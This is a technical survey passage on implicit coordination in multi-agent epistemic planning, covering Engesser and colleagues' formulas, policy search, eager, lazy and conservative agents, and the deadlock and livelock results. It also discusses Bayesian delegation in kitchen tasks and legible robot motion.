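The second line means that the owner of a1 knows that a1 is applicable and leads to a state in which the owner of a2 knows the same of a2, and so on until the goal. Engesser and colleagues derive this formula as the only one that satisfies two conditions. The first is that an empty plan qualifies exactly when the agents have already reached the goal. The second is that a longer plan qualifies exactly when the owner of its first action knows that the action is applicable and that the rest of the plan will qualify afterwards.

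They check Anne's plans from the moment when the key is already under the mat, and treat the goal as reached once Bob has the key. Three formulas matter:

| Plan | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bob reaches under the mat, checked as an ordinary plan | `((reach)) key` | True |
| Bob reaches under the mat, checked for implicit coordination | `K_Bob ((reach)) key` | False |
| Anne calls, then Bob reaches under the mat | `K_Anne ((call)) K_Bob ((reach)) key` | True |

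The first formula is true because the key is under the mat in w, the actual world, so reaching for it succeeds.

The second formula is true only if reaching succeeds in every world that Bob considers possible. It succeeds in w. In v he can still reach under the mat, so the action is applicable, but he finds nothing. Anne can work this out too, so she has no reason to expect Bob to try.

Evaluating the third formula starts with Anne, who considers only w possible. In w, what she tells Bob is true, so she can make the call. The call eliminates v, because her statement would be false there. Bob now considers only w possible, and reaching succeeds in w, so he knows that he will get the key. Anne knows that he will know this.

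The order of the knowledge operators matters. `K_Bob` comes after the call, so Bob needs to know how to continue only once he has heard from Anne. In another example from Engesser and colleagues, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can only hand it to agent 2, who can pass it on. Only someone who has held the letter knows the name on the envelope. Agent 1 can find an implicitly coordinated plan: hand the letter to agent 2, who then hands it to agent 3. Before the first handover, agents 2 and 3 cannot verify this plan, since for all they know the letter is for agent 2. Once agent 2 receives the letter and reads the name, it can find the remaining step.

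The definition is strict because it assumes that Bob acts only when success is guaranteed. A real friend locked out of the apartment would probably look under the mat without a call, so Anne's first plan might well work, but the definition still excludes it. The benefit of this strictness is that Anne's second plan does not depend on a lucky guess, though Bob must still be able to draw the conclusions she expects.

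### From sequences to policies

In the letter example, at the start agent 2 cannot find a sequence of actions that is sure to deliver the letter, but it can find a policy. The policy is to do nothing more if the letter turns out to be for agent 2, and otherwise to pass it to agent 3. Agent 2 can work this out before anyone moves because it knows that it will see the name.

A harder version of the letter problem always requires a policy. The agent holding the letter can check whether it is the addressee, but if it isn't, it does not learn who is. The agents solve the problem by passing the letter on until it reaches the addressee, so in the worst case every agent has to hold it.

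Engesser and colleagues also find a policy for the Russian card problem, which shows how agents can plan what to tell each other. Alice and her partner hold three cards each from a set of seven, and Eve holds the remaining one. Alice and her partner must learn each other's cards through public announcements, without letting Eve work out who holds any of those cards.

Alice holds 0, 1 and 2. In the policy the planner finds, she announces that her hand is one of 012, 034, 156, 236 and 245. Her partner holds three of the four cards 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each of the other four hands she lists contains two of these cards, and the partner holds at least one of them. So the partner can rule out all four hands and identify the entire deal.

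If Eve holds card 3, for example, she can rule out only two of the hands, 034 and 236, which leaves 012, 156 and 245. Each of the other six cards appears in at least one of these and is missing from at least one, so Eve cannot tell who holds any of them. The partner then announces Eve's card, and Alice can work out the partner's hand.

Alice can't know in advance whether the partner will name card 3, 4, 5 or 6, so her policy covers all four. But she can be sure the partner will be able to name the right one, because she has checked the announcement from the partner's perspective.

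In any state, a policy may prescribe actions for several agents, any of which may act first, but at most one action per agent.

### Why implicitly coordinated policies are harder to find

A strong policy must have an action ready for every state that might arise before the goal. Which states those are depends on whose uncertainty the planner takes into account. Engesser and colleagues compare two successor functions, which determine the states that may follow when an agent takes action a in state s:

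| Successor function | How the planner computes it | States after Bob reaches under the mat, with no call |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Apply a to s as it actually is | Bob has the key |
| Perspective-sensitive | Shift to the view of the agent taking a, then apply a | Bob has the key, or Bob has found nothing |

The policy "Bob reaches under the mat" is complete under the centralised function, because it can only lead to a goal state. Under the perspective-sensitive function, the policy also needs an action for the state in which Bob has found nothing. If the agents have no other actions, the policy has nothing useful to prescribe in that state, so no implicitly coordinated policy exists.

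An agent always considers the actual outcome possible and may consider others possible too. The perspective-sensitive function therefore returns every state that the centralised function returns, and sometimes more. Every implicitly coordinated policy also works as a centralised one, but some problems that a central planner can solve have no solution when each agent must work out for itself how to reach the goal.

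Anne's call fixes the policy by letting Bob rule out the second state. The agents could instead prepare for that state. If Bob could ring a neighbour with a spare key, his policy could be to try the mat first and the neighbour next. He would then be certain to get in even if Anne didn't call.

Engesser and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement always leaves someone able to continue without asking. Until agents following an implicitly coordinated policy reach the goal, at least one of them has an action to take and can verify, from what it knows at that moment, that the policy will succeed. The guarantee covers only agents that follow the same policy.

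### Searching for a policy

A policy needs only one good action in each situation, but it has to work for every outcome of that action. AND-OR search therefore alternates between two kinds of node. One successful action is enough at an or-node, but at an and-node the policy has to succeed in every state that might be the actual one. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a version of this search for implicitly coordinated policies, which they also ran on a robot.

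In one example, a woman asks a robot to help find her glasses. If she finds them first, a robot with the fixed plan "find the glasses, then announce where they are" could needlessly tell her that they are in her hands. To avoid this, the planner must recognise that she already knows where they are.

The goal also has to be common knowledge, since otherwise one agent might go on working after the other had finished the job.

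Suppose the glasses are in one of two boxes, nobody knows which, and only the robot can look inside. The search goes like this:

1. The root is an and-node with two marked worlds, one with the glasses in box 1 and one with them in box 2. The planner gives it an or-node as a child for each world.
2. At each or-node, the planner tries every action of every agent, after shifting to the perspective of the agent that would take it. The robot cannot begin by announcing "box 1". From its perspective both worlds are possible, and the announcement would be false in one of them. It can look in box 1.
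3. Looking leads to a new and-node. It still has two marked worlds, but the robot can now tell them apart. Both or-nodes from step 1 lead here, so the planner stores this node only once. It then adds an or-node for each world.
4. In one world the robot can announce "box 1", and in the other "box 2". Either announcement reaches the goal.

As the graph grows, the planner labels nodes solved or dead:

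| Node | Solved if | Dead if |
|---|---|---|
| Or-node | It is a goal state, or at least one child is solved | It is not a goal state, and all its children are dead |
| And-node | All its children are solved | At least one child is dead |

Whenever a node becomes solved or dead, the planner updates the nodes above it. In the example, the two announcements solve the or-nodes from step 3. Solving these nodes also solves the and-node above them, and the solution spreads up to the root. If the root had become dead instead, there would be no policy.

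To extract the policy, the planner works from the bottom up, labelling each node with the number of actions needed to reach a goal in the worst case. A goal state gets 0. An or-node gets one more than its lowest-numbered child, and an and-node gets the same number as its highest-numbered child. The root here gets 2, for one look and one announcement. The planner then follows the action leading to the lowest-numbered child from each or-node and every branch from each and-node. The number falls with each action, so the policy cannot loop. The policy also has the shortest possible worst case.

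The shortest policy is not always the most helpful. In the original example, the woman can look in the boxes too. The shortest policy is for her to look in one of them, because that single action tells her where the glasses are, and both agents know that it does. The robot then does best to wait, although she asked it for help. A planner that only counts actions does not favor policies in which the robot does the work.

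Planners need to recognise when two states are equivalent for the agents involved. The 2017 definitions allowed policies that no agent could carry out, because they prescribed different actions in two states where an agent knew exactly the same things. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann fix this by reducing all such states to a single standard form, so that the policy can contain only one entry for them. Even so, agents can acquire ever more complicated knowledge about each other's knowledge, so the search graph may never stop growing, and the search may run forever if the problem has no solution. Other planners avoid the general problem by translating a restricted version of it into ordinary nondeterministic planning.

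### The corridor with uncertain destinations

In the opening corridor example, each robot knew the other's destination. Nebel and colleagues also study destination uncertainty, where each robot knows its own destination but only a set of possible destinations for the other. The layout stays the same, with v1, v2 and v3 in a row and v4 branching off v2.

| Robot | Start | Actual destination | Other destination its partner considers possible |
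|---|---|---|---|
| S (square) | v1 | v3 | v4 |
| C (circular) | v3 | v2 | v1 |

The robots cannot discuss their destinations. A robot that has arrived can announce it, for example by visibly powering down, but it cannot move again afterwards. Without this announcement, the other robots could not tell whether a robot standing on its destination had finished or was passing through.

When both destinations were known, the shortest plan took five moves. C went to v4, S went to v3, and C came back to v2. This plan still takes both robots to their destinations, but C can no longer verify this. As far as C knows, S might be heading for v4, in which case the plan would leave S in the wrong cell. Like Anne's first plan, it works in the actual world, but an agent that has to act does not know that.

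C therefore has to wait in v1 so that S can reach both v3 and v4. Either of those might be S's destination, and every route passes through v2, so C can't wait in any of the three. Nebel and colleagues call such a configuration a stepping stone for S. S can reach each of its possible destinations without anyone else moving, and whichever one it announces, the agents can still solve the rest of the problem. Here C can either stay in v1 or move to v2 once S has finished.

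C cannot safely finish first, because powering down in v2 would cut v3 off from v4, and S might be on the wrong side.

The only obstacle is that S is standing in v1, where C needs to wait. S therefore starts by moving out of the way:

| Moves | Robot | Route | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | S | v1 to v2 to v4 | Free v1 and leave v2 open |
| 3–4 | C | v3 to v2 to v1 | Let S reach either v3 or v4 |
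| 5–6 | S | v4 to v2 to v3 | Reach its destination and announce it |
| 7 | C | v1 to v2 | Reach its destination and announce it |

This takes seven moves and two announcements. The moves are the same as in the longer plan from the original corridor, where there was no reason to prefer that plan to the shorter one. The policy also covers the other destinations. If S were bound for v4, it would announce success there and skip moves 5 and 6. If C were bound for v1, it would announce success there.

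Because of perspective shifts, S has to plan for cases it knows are not real. S knows it is going to v3, but when it plans moves 3 and 4, it has to take C's perspective and disregard that knowledge, because C must be able to justify those moves without knowing S's destination. The same applies in reverse when S plans its own later moves from C's point of view. These shifts could produce many branches, but Nebel and colleagues prove that a plan only needs to branch at stepping stones. Removing the other branches never makes the worst case longer.

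Bolander and colleagues (2018) conclude that S has to move first, which is true if the plan must have the shortest worst case. But C can also move first and still be certain of success. C goes to v4, S goes to v3, and C then goes through v2 to v1. The robots have reached a stepping stone after six moves instead of four. If S's destination is v4, S needs two more moves and C needs one, so the total is nine moves.

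With the actual destinations, C's opening could be quicker. The robots would finish in five moves if S announced success as soon as it reached v3 and C then moved to v2. But C cannot know this when it has to decide, so it would risk nine moves for the chance of five. If both robots minimise the longest run they consider possible, both want S to go first. Bolander and colleagues (2018) find that S's policy then succeeds whichever of the best policies C has chosen.

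The two extra moves are needed because C does not know S's destination. If S could tell C at the start that it was heading for v3, C would know that it could safely wait at v4, and the robots could use the five-move plan. S would not need to know C's destination, because C could reach both v1 and v2 once S had settled in v3.

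## What happens when separately made plans meet

Agents that plan separately may choose different strong policies, and a strong policy is guaranteed to reach the goal only if every agent follows it. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2020) point out in *Epistemic Planning Tutorial* that an agent with an implicitly coordinated plan knows that its partner will be able to take the next step, but not that the partner intends to take it.

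### Joint execution with replanning

Nebel and colleagues define precisely what happens when such agents start to act. Each agent first computes a plan for the whole group. The agents then repeat these steps:

1. An agent is ready to act if its plan starts with one of its own moves.
2. One of the ready agents acts. The model leaves open which one, as in a real-time board game where the fastest player moves.
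3. Every other agent compares this move with the first move of its own plan. If they match, it crosses the move off. If not, it replans.
4. Execution stops when no agent is ready to act.

An agent's move can surprise the others, but the goal remains reachable afterwards because the agent was following a plan that reaches it. Joint execution can therefore fail only by stopping before reaching the goal or by continuing forever.

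Agents can also do the replanning in advance. Nebel and Mattmüller (2019), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe agents whose policies cover every solvable situation that could arise, including those that occur only if a partner makes an unexpected move. Such an agent looks up its next action instead of computing it, as a replanning agent would.

### Two lazy agents at a door

Somebody knocks, and Anne and Bob both want the door open. Either of them could open it, and each plans for the other to do it. Both plans are correct and only one move long, but neither starts with the planner's own move, so nobody acts and execution never begins.

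Anne and Bob are lazy agents. If two plans are identical up to some point, and then the agent itself moves next in one but somebody else does in the other, Nebel and colleagues call the second plan lazy for that agent. An eager agent never produces a lazy plan. In the corridor deadlock, C's seven-move plan was lazy because the five-move plan would have let C move first.

Bolander and colleagues define a deadlock as a situation where the agents have not reached the goal, at least one agent's policy specifies how to continue, and no agent's policy calls for that agent itself to act. The second condition distinguishes a deadlock from a dead end, where no agent's policy specifies how to continue.

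Eager agents cannot deadlock. If they did, with Anne waiting for Bob, Anne would have a strong policy in which Bob acts now. A strong policy gives Bob an action only if he can know that it will work, so Bob could adopt this policy too. Because he prefers to act, he would already be acting. In the corridor, each eager robot chooses the plan that starts with its own move, and whichever robot doesn't get to go first replans.

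A lazy Anne and an eager Bob would also get the door open, but someone would have to assign them those roles beforehand, and these agents are supposed to coordinate without that kind of agreement.

### Two eager agents and a chess piece

Eagerness causes trouble of its own. Bolander and colleagues place a chess piece in the middle of a row of five cells:

```
   1        2        3        4        5
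target             piece             target
```

Agent 1 can only push the piece left, one cell at a time, and agent 2 can only push it right. They share the goal of getting it to either target, and both can see everything. Two pushes by the same agent would be enough to reach a target.

A naively eager agent prefers its own actions however long the resulting plan is. Agent 1 therefore pushes left from cells 2, 3 and 4, and agent 2 pushes right from the same cells. If they take turns, the piece moves back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever. Each policy is strong, since either agent could complete the task if the other did nothing.

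Some runs succeed, for example when agent 1 pushes twice before agent 2 reacts. If a fair coin toss determined who pushed each time, the piece would reach a target after four pushes on average, and an endless run would have probability zero. But the model includes no such coin toss, and two agents with similar reaction times could easily alternate.

Nebel and colleagues find the same failure in path finding. Robots S and C stand on opposite sides of a ring of eight cells and have to swap places. The quickest way is for both to go round in the same direction, which takes eight moves in total. Simple eager robots can do this instead:

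| Move | Robot | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | Clockwise | C did not expect this and replans |
| 2 | C | Anticlockwise | S replans |
| 3 | S | Anticlockwise | S is back at its start, and C replans |
| 4 | C | Clockwise | Both robots are back where they began |

None of the plans behind these moves visits the same arrangement twice, but the robots still loop during execution because each new plan starts from the current situation and doesn't account for how they got there.

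### Preferring one's own move among the shortest plans

An optimally eager agent considers only the shortest plans and, among those, prefers its own moves. With the piece in cell 3, either target is two pushes away, so both agents are ready to act. Suppose agent 1 goes first and pushes the piece to cell 2. The left target is now one push away and the right target three. In agent 2's only shortest plan, agent 1 makes the next push, so agent 2 waits. On the ring, after S's first clockwise move, seven moves remain if both robots go clockwise, and C goes clockwise too.

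Nebel and colleagues prove by induction that this always works in path finding with known destinations, as long as the problem has a solution. Suppose the shortest plan from the current situation has n moves:

- Every agent holds a plan of n moves, and since they are all eager, at least one of them is ready to act.
- After that agent moves, the rest of its plan reaches the goal in n − 1 moves.
- No plan can now be shorter than that. If one were, putting the move just made in front of it would have given a plan of fewer than n moves.
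- Agents that expected the move have n − 1 moves left in their plans, and agents that replan find a new plan of n − 1 moves.

The same argument applies after each move until no moves remain. The agents therefore finish in the fewest possible moves, whichever of them acts at each step, and even if they keep changing their planned route.

Bolander and colleagues extend the result to policies under what they call uniform observability. The agents may be unable to tell some situations apart, but these must be the same situations for all of them, both at the start and after every action. The number that falls is then the length of the longest run the policy allows, which drops by at least one with every action.

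Finding a shortest plan is computationally hard, however, and an optimally eager agent may have to do it again after each move.

### Keeping the moves already made

Conservative agents avoid loops without looking for shortest plans. When a conservative agent replans, it plans from the original situation and keeps the moves already made as the fixed start of its new plan. Since a plan may not pass through the same arrangement twice, the agents can never return to an arrangement they have left. On the ring, this rules out the fourth move, which would restore the starting position.

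Conservative eager agents always succeed in path finding if the problem has a solution. There are only finitely many arrangements and the agents never repeat one, so the execution must end. It can't end before the agents reach the goal, because the last agent to move still has a plan that includes every move so far and leads to the goal, and eager agents do not deadlock.

The execution can be absurdly long, though. In an example from Nebel and colleagues, each agent has a private track of two cells and only has to move from one to the other. Nobody is in anybody's way. Write 0 for an agent at its start and 1 for an agent at its destination, so that three agents begin at 000 and must reach 111. Three moves are enough, but conservative eager agents may take seven:

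| Move | Agent that moves | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third | 001 |
| 2 | Second | 011 |
| 3 | Third | 010 |
| 4 | First | 110 |
| 5 | Second | 100 |
| 6 | Third | 101 |
| 7 | Second | 111 |

After move 2, only the first agent still has to cross, yet the third agent steps back off its destination. This move doesn't repeat an earlier arrangement, and the goal can still be reached afterward, so a plan in which the third agent left the next move to another agent would count as lazy.

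The agents have now passed through all eight arrangements, changing one digit at a time. An ordering of this kind is a Gray code, which engineers use in counters. With n agents there are 2ⁿ arrangements, and if n is odd, the agents may visit every one of them before they finish:

| Agents | Direct moves | Moves in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 |
| 9 | 9 | 511 |

If n is even, the worst case is one move shorter. Each agent must make an odd number of moves to end up on the other side, so the total number of moves for an even number of agents is even.

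This length builds up through replanning, as one agent after another finds a reason to move. No single agent plans a sequence this long. The shortest plan that an eager agent can make for nine agents has 17 moves. The agents also have to remember every move they have made so that they can tell which arrangements to avoid.

### Agents that know different things

The induction for optimally eager agents works because all the agents count the same number of remaining moves, but agents with different knowledge may get different counts.

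Suppose agent 1 can't tell whether the chess piece starts in cell 3 or cell 4, and agent 2 can't tell whether it starts in cell 2 or cell 3. It is actually in cell 3, and both agents know about both targets. If each agent uses its own worst case, each decides that the other should push:

| Whose worst case | Cost of going left | Cost of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 2's | 2 | 3 |
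| The pushing agent's | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows the remedy Bolander and colleagues propose, in which every agent measures the cost of an action from the perspective of whoever takes it. The two directions then cost the same, and both agents are ready to act. Once agent 1 has pushed the piece left, going left costs 2 and going right still costs 3, so agent 2 lets agent 1 finish.

With costs measured this way, optimally eager agents never deadlock, even if their knowledge differs. Suppose some agents were waiting for one another in a circle. Bolander and colleagues show that the cost of finishing, as each agent assesses it, cannot rise from one agent to the next, so all the costs around the circle would have to be equal. Each agent would then have a policy in which it acted itself at the same cost as waiting, and an eager agent would have chosen that policy.

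Endless execution is harder to prevent. Now let both agents see where the piece is, but let agent 1 know only that cell 1 is a target and agent 2 know only that cell 5 is. Each is unsure about the other end. In fact both cells are targets, and the piece has to reach either of them. (The goal formula in the 2018 paper would put the piece in both cells at once. Bolander (2024), in *Implicit coordination for epistemic planning and human-robot collaboration*, gives the either-or version that fits the example.)

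For all agent 1 knows, cell 1 is the only target, so a policy that agent 1 can trust has to take the piece there. For the same reason, agent 2 can only trust a policy that takes it to cell 5. If they alternate, the number of pushes that each agent thinks are left no longer falls steadily:

| Piece in cell | Agent 1's count | Agent 2's count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, after agent 1 pushes | 1 | 3 |
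| 3, after agent 2 pushes | 2 | 2 |

Every push shortens one agent's plan and lengthens the other's. When both agents knew both targets, agent 2's count also fell to 1 after the first push.

Preferences can't help here because in each situation an agent has exactly one action that belongs to a policy it knows to be strong. Lazy, eager and optimally eager agents would therefore all do the same thing. Bolander and colleagues conclude that for every group of two or more agents, there is a solvable task on which the group has unsuccessful executions. No way of choosing among strong policies can therefore guarantee success on all solvable tasks. Such groups may still succeed on other tasks, and on some runs of this one, such as when agent 1 makes two quick pushes.

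As Nebel and Mattmüller state in their summary, the result also covers only policies that depend on the current situation and not on its history. Once agent 1 had pushed the piece to cell 2, a conservative agent 2 could not push it back without repeating a position, so it would have no plan of its own and agent 1 would complete the task. Agent 2 might also infer from agent 1's push that there is a target on the left. In the 2016 version of their paper, Bolander and colleagues suggest that one such push by each agent would reveal both targets.

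The agents could tell each other what they know. Both would then know both targets, and optimally eager agents would succeed. But an agent that minimises the number of actions has no reason to do this. Agent 1's own plan already looks certain to work in two pushes, and an announcement would add a third action. The agents would see a reason to talk only if they anticipated the conflict between their plans, and nothing in their planning makes them look for it.

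### Uncertain destinations

Path finding with uncertain destinations is a much narrower problem than epistemic planning in general, so optimally eager robots might have been safe there. Nebel and colleagues construct a map on which they are not. Two robots are back where they began after four moves:

| Move | Robot | Actions still needed in the worst case, as the robot counted before moving |
|---|---|---|
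| 1 | Second robot advances | 14 |
| 2 | First robot advances and blocks the second | 10 |
| 3 | Second robot backs off and blocks the first | 14 |
| 4 | First robot turns back to go the other way round | 13 |

The first robot's count goes up from 10 to 13 between its two moves. A robot heading straight for its destination can use its private knowledge of where that is, while its partner has to allow for every possible destination. Each robot therefore gives its own direct route a lower count than the other robot would.

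Combining conservatism with optimality solves this:

| Agents | Known destinations | Uncertain destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Optimally eager | Succeed in the fewest moves | May go on forever |
| Conservative eager | Succeed, but may take exponentially long | The same |
| Conservative and optimally eager | Succeed in the fewest moves | Succeed in a polynomial number of moves |

Once one robot has moved, the other's new plan has to begin with that move and justify it from the first robot's point of view, so the second robot can't use what it knows about its own destination. When both robots have moved, each has had to plan without its private knowledge, so both count the same number of remaining actions, and replanning can't increase that number. Nebel and colleagues show that the number of moves then grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of cells.

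Some agents may have to wait without a plan. Another example has three robots, S, C and T. As far as T knows, S and C might have destinations that they cannot both reach, so T finds no plan. S knows its own destination and can see that its arrival would resolve the uncertainty. When S sets off, C is also left without a plan, because C can't justify S's first move without knowing S's destination. C and T wait until S announces that it has arrived, and then both can plan again.

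### Passing a token

In *Token-based Execution Semantics for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, Engesser, Mattmüller and colleagues prevent endless execution by having the agents share a single token. Only the agent holding the token may act or pass it on. Agent 1, if it holds the token, pushes the chess piece left twice while agent 2 can only watch.

According to Bolander and colleagues' tutorial, with the token, all executions are finite if the agents follow optimal policies that cover every solvable situation. The token preserves a task's solutions as long as the holder can always work out who should have it next. Otherwise, adding it may make a solvable task unsolvable. Before they start, the agents also have to accept the token rule and know who holds the token first, so the token is a small piece of plan-time coordination, much like a social law.

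### What the guarantees assume

All these results are about cooperative agents. If agent 1's goal were to have the piece only in cell 1, it would have reason to undo agent 2's pushes. Every agent must also be of the right type. A single naively eager agent can keep an optimally eager partner pushing forever. Agent 2 pushes the piece from cell 3 to cell 4, the naive agent 1 pushes it back, and agent 2 then has the same reason to push it again.

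The agents are assumed to act one at a time, each finishing before the next begins. If both pushed the piece at once, it might not move, and neither agent's count would fall. Two robots that entered v2 together would collide. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that assuming one action at a time may be unrealistic, but they see no obvious way to define a parallel version.

Finally, the agents must correctly observe what the others have done. Suppose agent 1 has pushed the piece to cell 2 and agent 2 mistakes this for cell 4. Agent 2 then thinks that one more push to the right will reach the target, so it pushes right, which moves the piece back to the middle. Both agents are optimally eager and know both targets, but they are counting from different positions, so the guarantee no longer applies.

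## Inferring partners' intentions from what they do

In the chess-piece example, agent 1's push moved the piece, but agent 2 could also have used it to infer something about a target. The replanning agents described so far, including those in the impossibility result, ignore such evidence. An agent that infers intentions from moves can sometimes coordinate where other agents have no plan, but it has to assume something about how its partner chooses moves.

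### A move that rules out a destination

Game theorists use the term forward induction for working out what a player intends from the moves it has already made, on the assumption that it had good reasons for them. Nebel, in *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty*, applies the idea to robots that don't know each other's destinations. The smallest example has six cells:

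```
v1 --- v2 --- v3 --- v4 --- v5
              |
              v6
```

| Robot | Start | Actual destination | Other destination its partner considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | v2 | v4 | v1 |
| C | v4 | v2 | v5 |

The robots have to swap places. S can step aside into v6, which lets C reach either v2 or v5. But if C powers down in v2, it cuts S off from v1, and as far as C knows, S might be going there, so C can't justify the move. No other first move by S works either, and by symmetry, no first move by C does. Under the rules used so far, neither robot has a plan.

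However, C can infer S's destination from the detour. If S were bound for v1, it could have gone there in one move and announced its arrival. It went the other way, so C can conclude that S is bound for v4. C then moves to v2 and announces success, and S goes from v6 to v4. The whole exchange takes six moves.

In general, the observers compute two shortest plans for each possible destination of the robot that moved. One plan starts with the moves they saw, and the other starts differently. In the example, the worst-case lengths are:

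| S's destination | Without the detour to v6 | With the detour |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 3 moves | At least 7 moves |
| v4 | No plan | 6 moves |

The observers drop a destination if the plan without the observed moves is shorter than the plan with them, and keep it if the lengths are equal. If no plan exists, they treat its length as infinite. Here they drop v1 and keep v4. Every robot can make this comparison, so the result becomes common knowledge, and S can rely on it when planning the detour.

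Inferences of this kind can build on one another. In a larger example from Nebel, a third robot has three possible destinations. It rules out two of them by making two successive journeys, and everyone then knows where it is going.

### Probabilities instead of exclusions

Partners sometimes take detours for no good reason, so a Bayesian agent can treat a move as evidence against an intention without ruling that intention out. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu et al., 2020) introduced one such method, Bayesian delegation. Its agents prepare meals in a simulated kitchen inspired by the video game *Overcooked* and cannot communicate before or during the work.

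A recipe consists of subtasks, such as chopping a tomato or putting lettuce on a plate. An allocation assigns each agent to a subtask. With two agents and two subtasks there are four allocations, and in two of them both agents work on the same subtask. After every time step, each agent updates the probability of each allocation:

```
P(allocation | history)  ∝  P(allocation) × product over t of P(actions at t | state at t, allocation)
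```

The prior, P(allocation), is zero if a subtask can't start yet and higher for subtasks that the agents could finish quickly. The agent calculates a value Q for how much an action would help with the subtask, and sets the action's probability proportional to exp(β × Q). β is how reliably the agent expects its partners to pick good actions. At β = 0 it expects them to act at random, and at very large β it expects them to make no mistakes.

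Suppose a partner stands between the tomatoes on its left and the lettuce on its right. It can step only left or right, and Q is minus the number of steps still needed. A step towards the right ingredient then scores 2 more than a step away from it. With β = 1, the partner steps the right way with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 0.88. The lettuce is a little closer, so the prior favours it. The partner steps left:

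| Partner's subtask | Prior | Probability of a step left | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop the tomato | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 | 0.83 |
| Chop the lettuce | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.072 | 0.17 |

The last column is each product divided by their sum, 0.424. After one step, the observer has gone from mildly expecting lettuce to fairly strongly expecting tomato, so it has good reason to take the lettuce. With β = 0.3, the same step would raise the tomato's probability only to 0.55, and it would take three steps left to reach 0.80. As β grows, the probability of a wasteful step approaches zero, and the update comes to resemble Nebel's rule.

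The agent also estimates its own subtask in this way. It uses only the history that everyone has seen and ignores what it privately meant to do, so its estimate should be close to its partner's. It then adopts the most probable allocation. If the agents have different subtasks, it plans around its partner's expected movements. If they share one, it plans as if a single planner controlled them both, then carries out its own share. Each agent computes this joint plan separately, without any agreement, and relies on the others to arrive at something similar.

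### The kitchen experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of three kitchens and three recipes, with 20 random seeds and a limit of 100 time steps. They compared it with four simpler agents, each working with copies of itself:

| Agent | How it chooses a subtask | Average steps, two agents | Average steps, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian delegation | As described above | 35.3 | 34.5 |
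| Fixed beliefs | Keeps the prior, whatever its partners do | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform priors | Starts with all allocations equally likely, then updates | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Divide and conquer | Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Greedy | Takes the subtask it can finish fastest and ignores its partners | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Learning from observed actions made little difference on average with two agents. The fixed-belief agents needed only about two more steps, roughly the standard error of the difference. Most of the advantage over the weaker agents came from a sensible prior and the ability to share a subtask.

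Observation mattered more with three agents, and in recipes that agents could finish in several orders. For example, they can combine a salad's tomato, lettuce and plate in three orders. In the kitchen where a counter completely separates the agents, neither can do everything alone, so they have to settle on the same order. Agents that didn't learn often got stuck there, one holding the plate and the other the lettuce, with neither putting its item down for the other to take.

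Bayesian delegation also helped with unfamiliar partners. Two greedy agents needed 71.1 steps on average, while a greedy agent paired with a Bayesian one needed 58.9. But averaged over partners of all the other types, agents using Bayesian delegation took 48.3 steps and agents with uniform priors took 48.8, so the choice of prior mattered less in mixed teams.

In a separate experiment, 45 people watched six scenes from the kitchen and judged which subtask each agent was doing. Their judgements matched the Bayesian agent's estimates more closely than those of the four simpler agents. In one scene, an agent carries a chopped tomato to a counter. It might be about to plate the tomato or freeing its hands to chop lettuce. A few steps later, plating becomes the more probable explanation.

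All these agents could see the whole kitchen. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) extends the method to agents that can see only part of it, and to orders that arrive during the work. The agents treat a message as further evidence, multiplying the probability of each allocation by the probability of the message under that allocation, which they take from a language model. An agent speaks only when its uncertainty about the allocation passes a threshold. Talking saved the agents 18 steps on average when they could see only part of the kitchen, but made little difference when they could see all of it. The experiments were small, with two layouts and six runs per configuration, and agents could send messages without penalty and every message arrived.

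### Moving so that others can tell

An agent can also choose moves that reveal its intentions. Suppose the quickest routes to the tomatoes and to the lettuce both start with a step straight ahead. That step is equally probable under both subtasks, so an observer can't tell from it which one the agent is pursuing. If the agent turns left immediately instead, it may walk further, but its partner will know sooner what it is doing.

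Researchers call behaviour legible when it makes an agent's intentions easy to infer. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, found that more legible plans are generally less efficient, and that some planning domains leave more room for legibility than others. A team can still gain overall if observers use the time that legibility saves them. In the experiments of *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), teams whose agents could act legibly were more efficient in collaborative tasks.

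*Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) describes a method for robots that can't rely on a radio link. Each robot infers from its own observations where its teammates are heading, then takes their perspective to infer what they can tell about its own intentions. It chooses its moves using active inference, which scores actions by a quantity called free energy. Broadly, an action scores well if it brings the robot closer to its goal and reduces uncertainty. Because the teammates' uncertainty matters too, a robot may exaggerate its path, turning towards its destination early so that the others can rule out other destinations.

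Bramblett and colleagues tested the method on robots that had to meet at one place or divide tasks among themselves, and on longer missions with several tasks. They also ran it on laboratory robots. Robots using the method did better than greedy robots and robots that reasoned only from their own point of view.

Reasoner and Bezzo (2026), in *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations*, measured the benefit of such reasoning in a search. The robots exchange no messages as they look for a task that needs the whole team and whose location is unknown. Each robot predicts where every teammate should be. If a teammate turns up somewhere else, the robot takes this as evidence that the teammate has found the task.

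A robot that has found the task can use this to bring a teammate to it. The robot drives to the side of the teammate that faces away from the task and lets itself be seen. The teammate follows its search rule and turns away from the robot it didn't expect, which sends it towards the task.

Robots that find the task later have to work out what has already happened. Suppose the blue robot finds the task and leaves to fetch the red robot. When the green robot arrives, it reconstructs the blue robot's route, infers that the blue robot probably got there first and went to fetch the red one, and waits.

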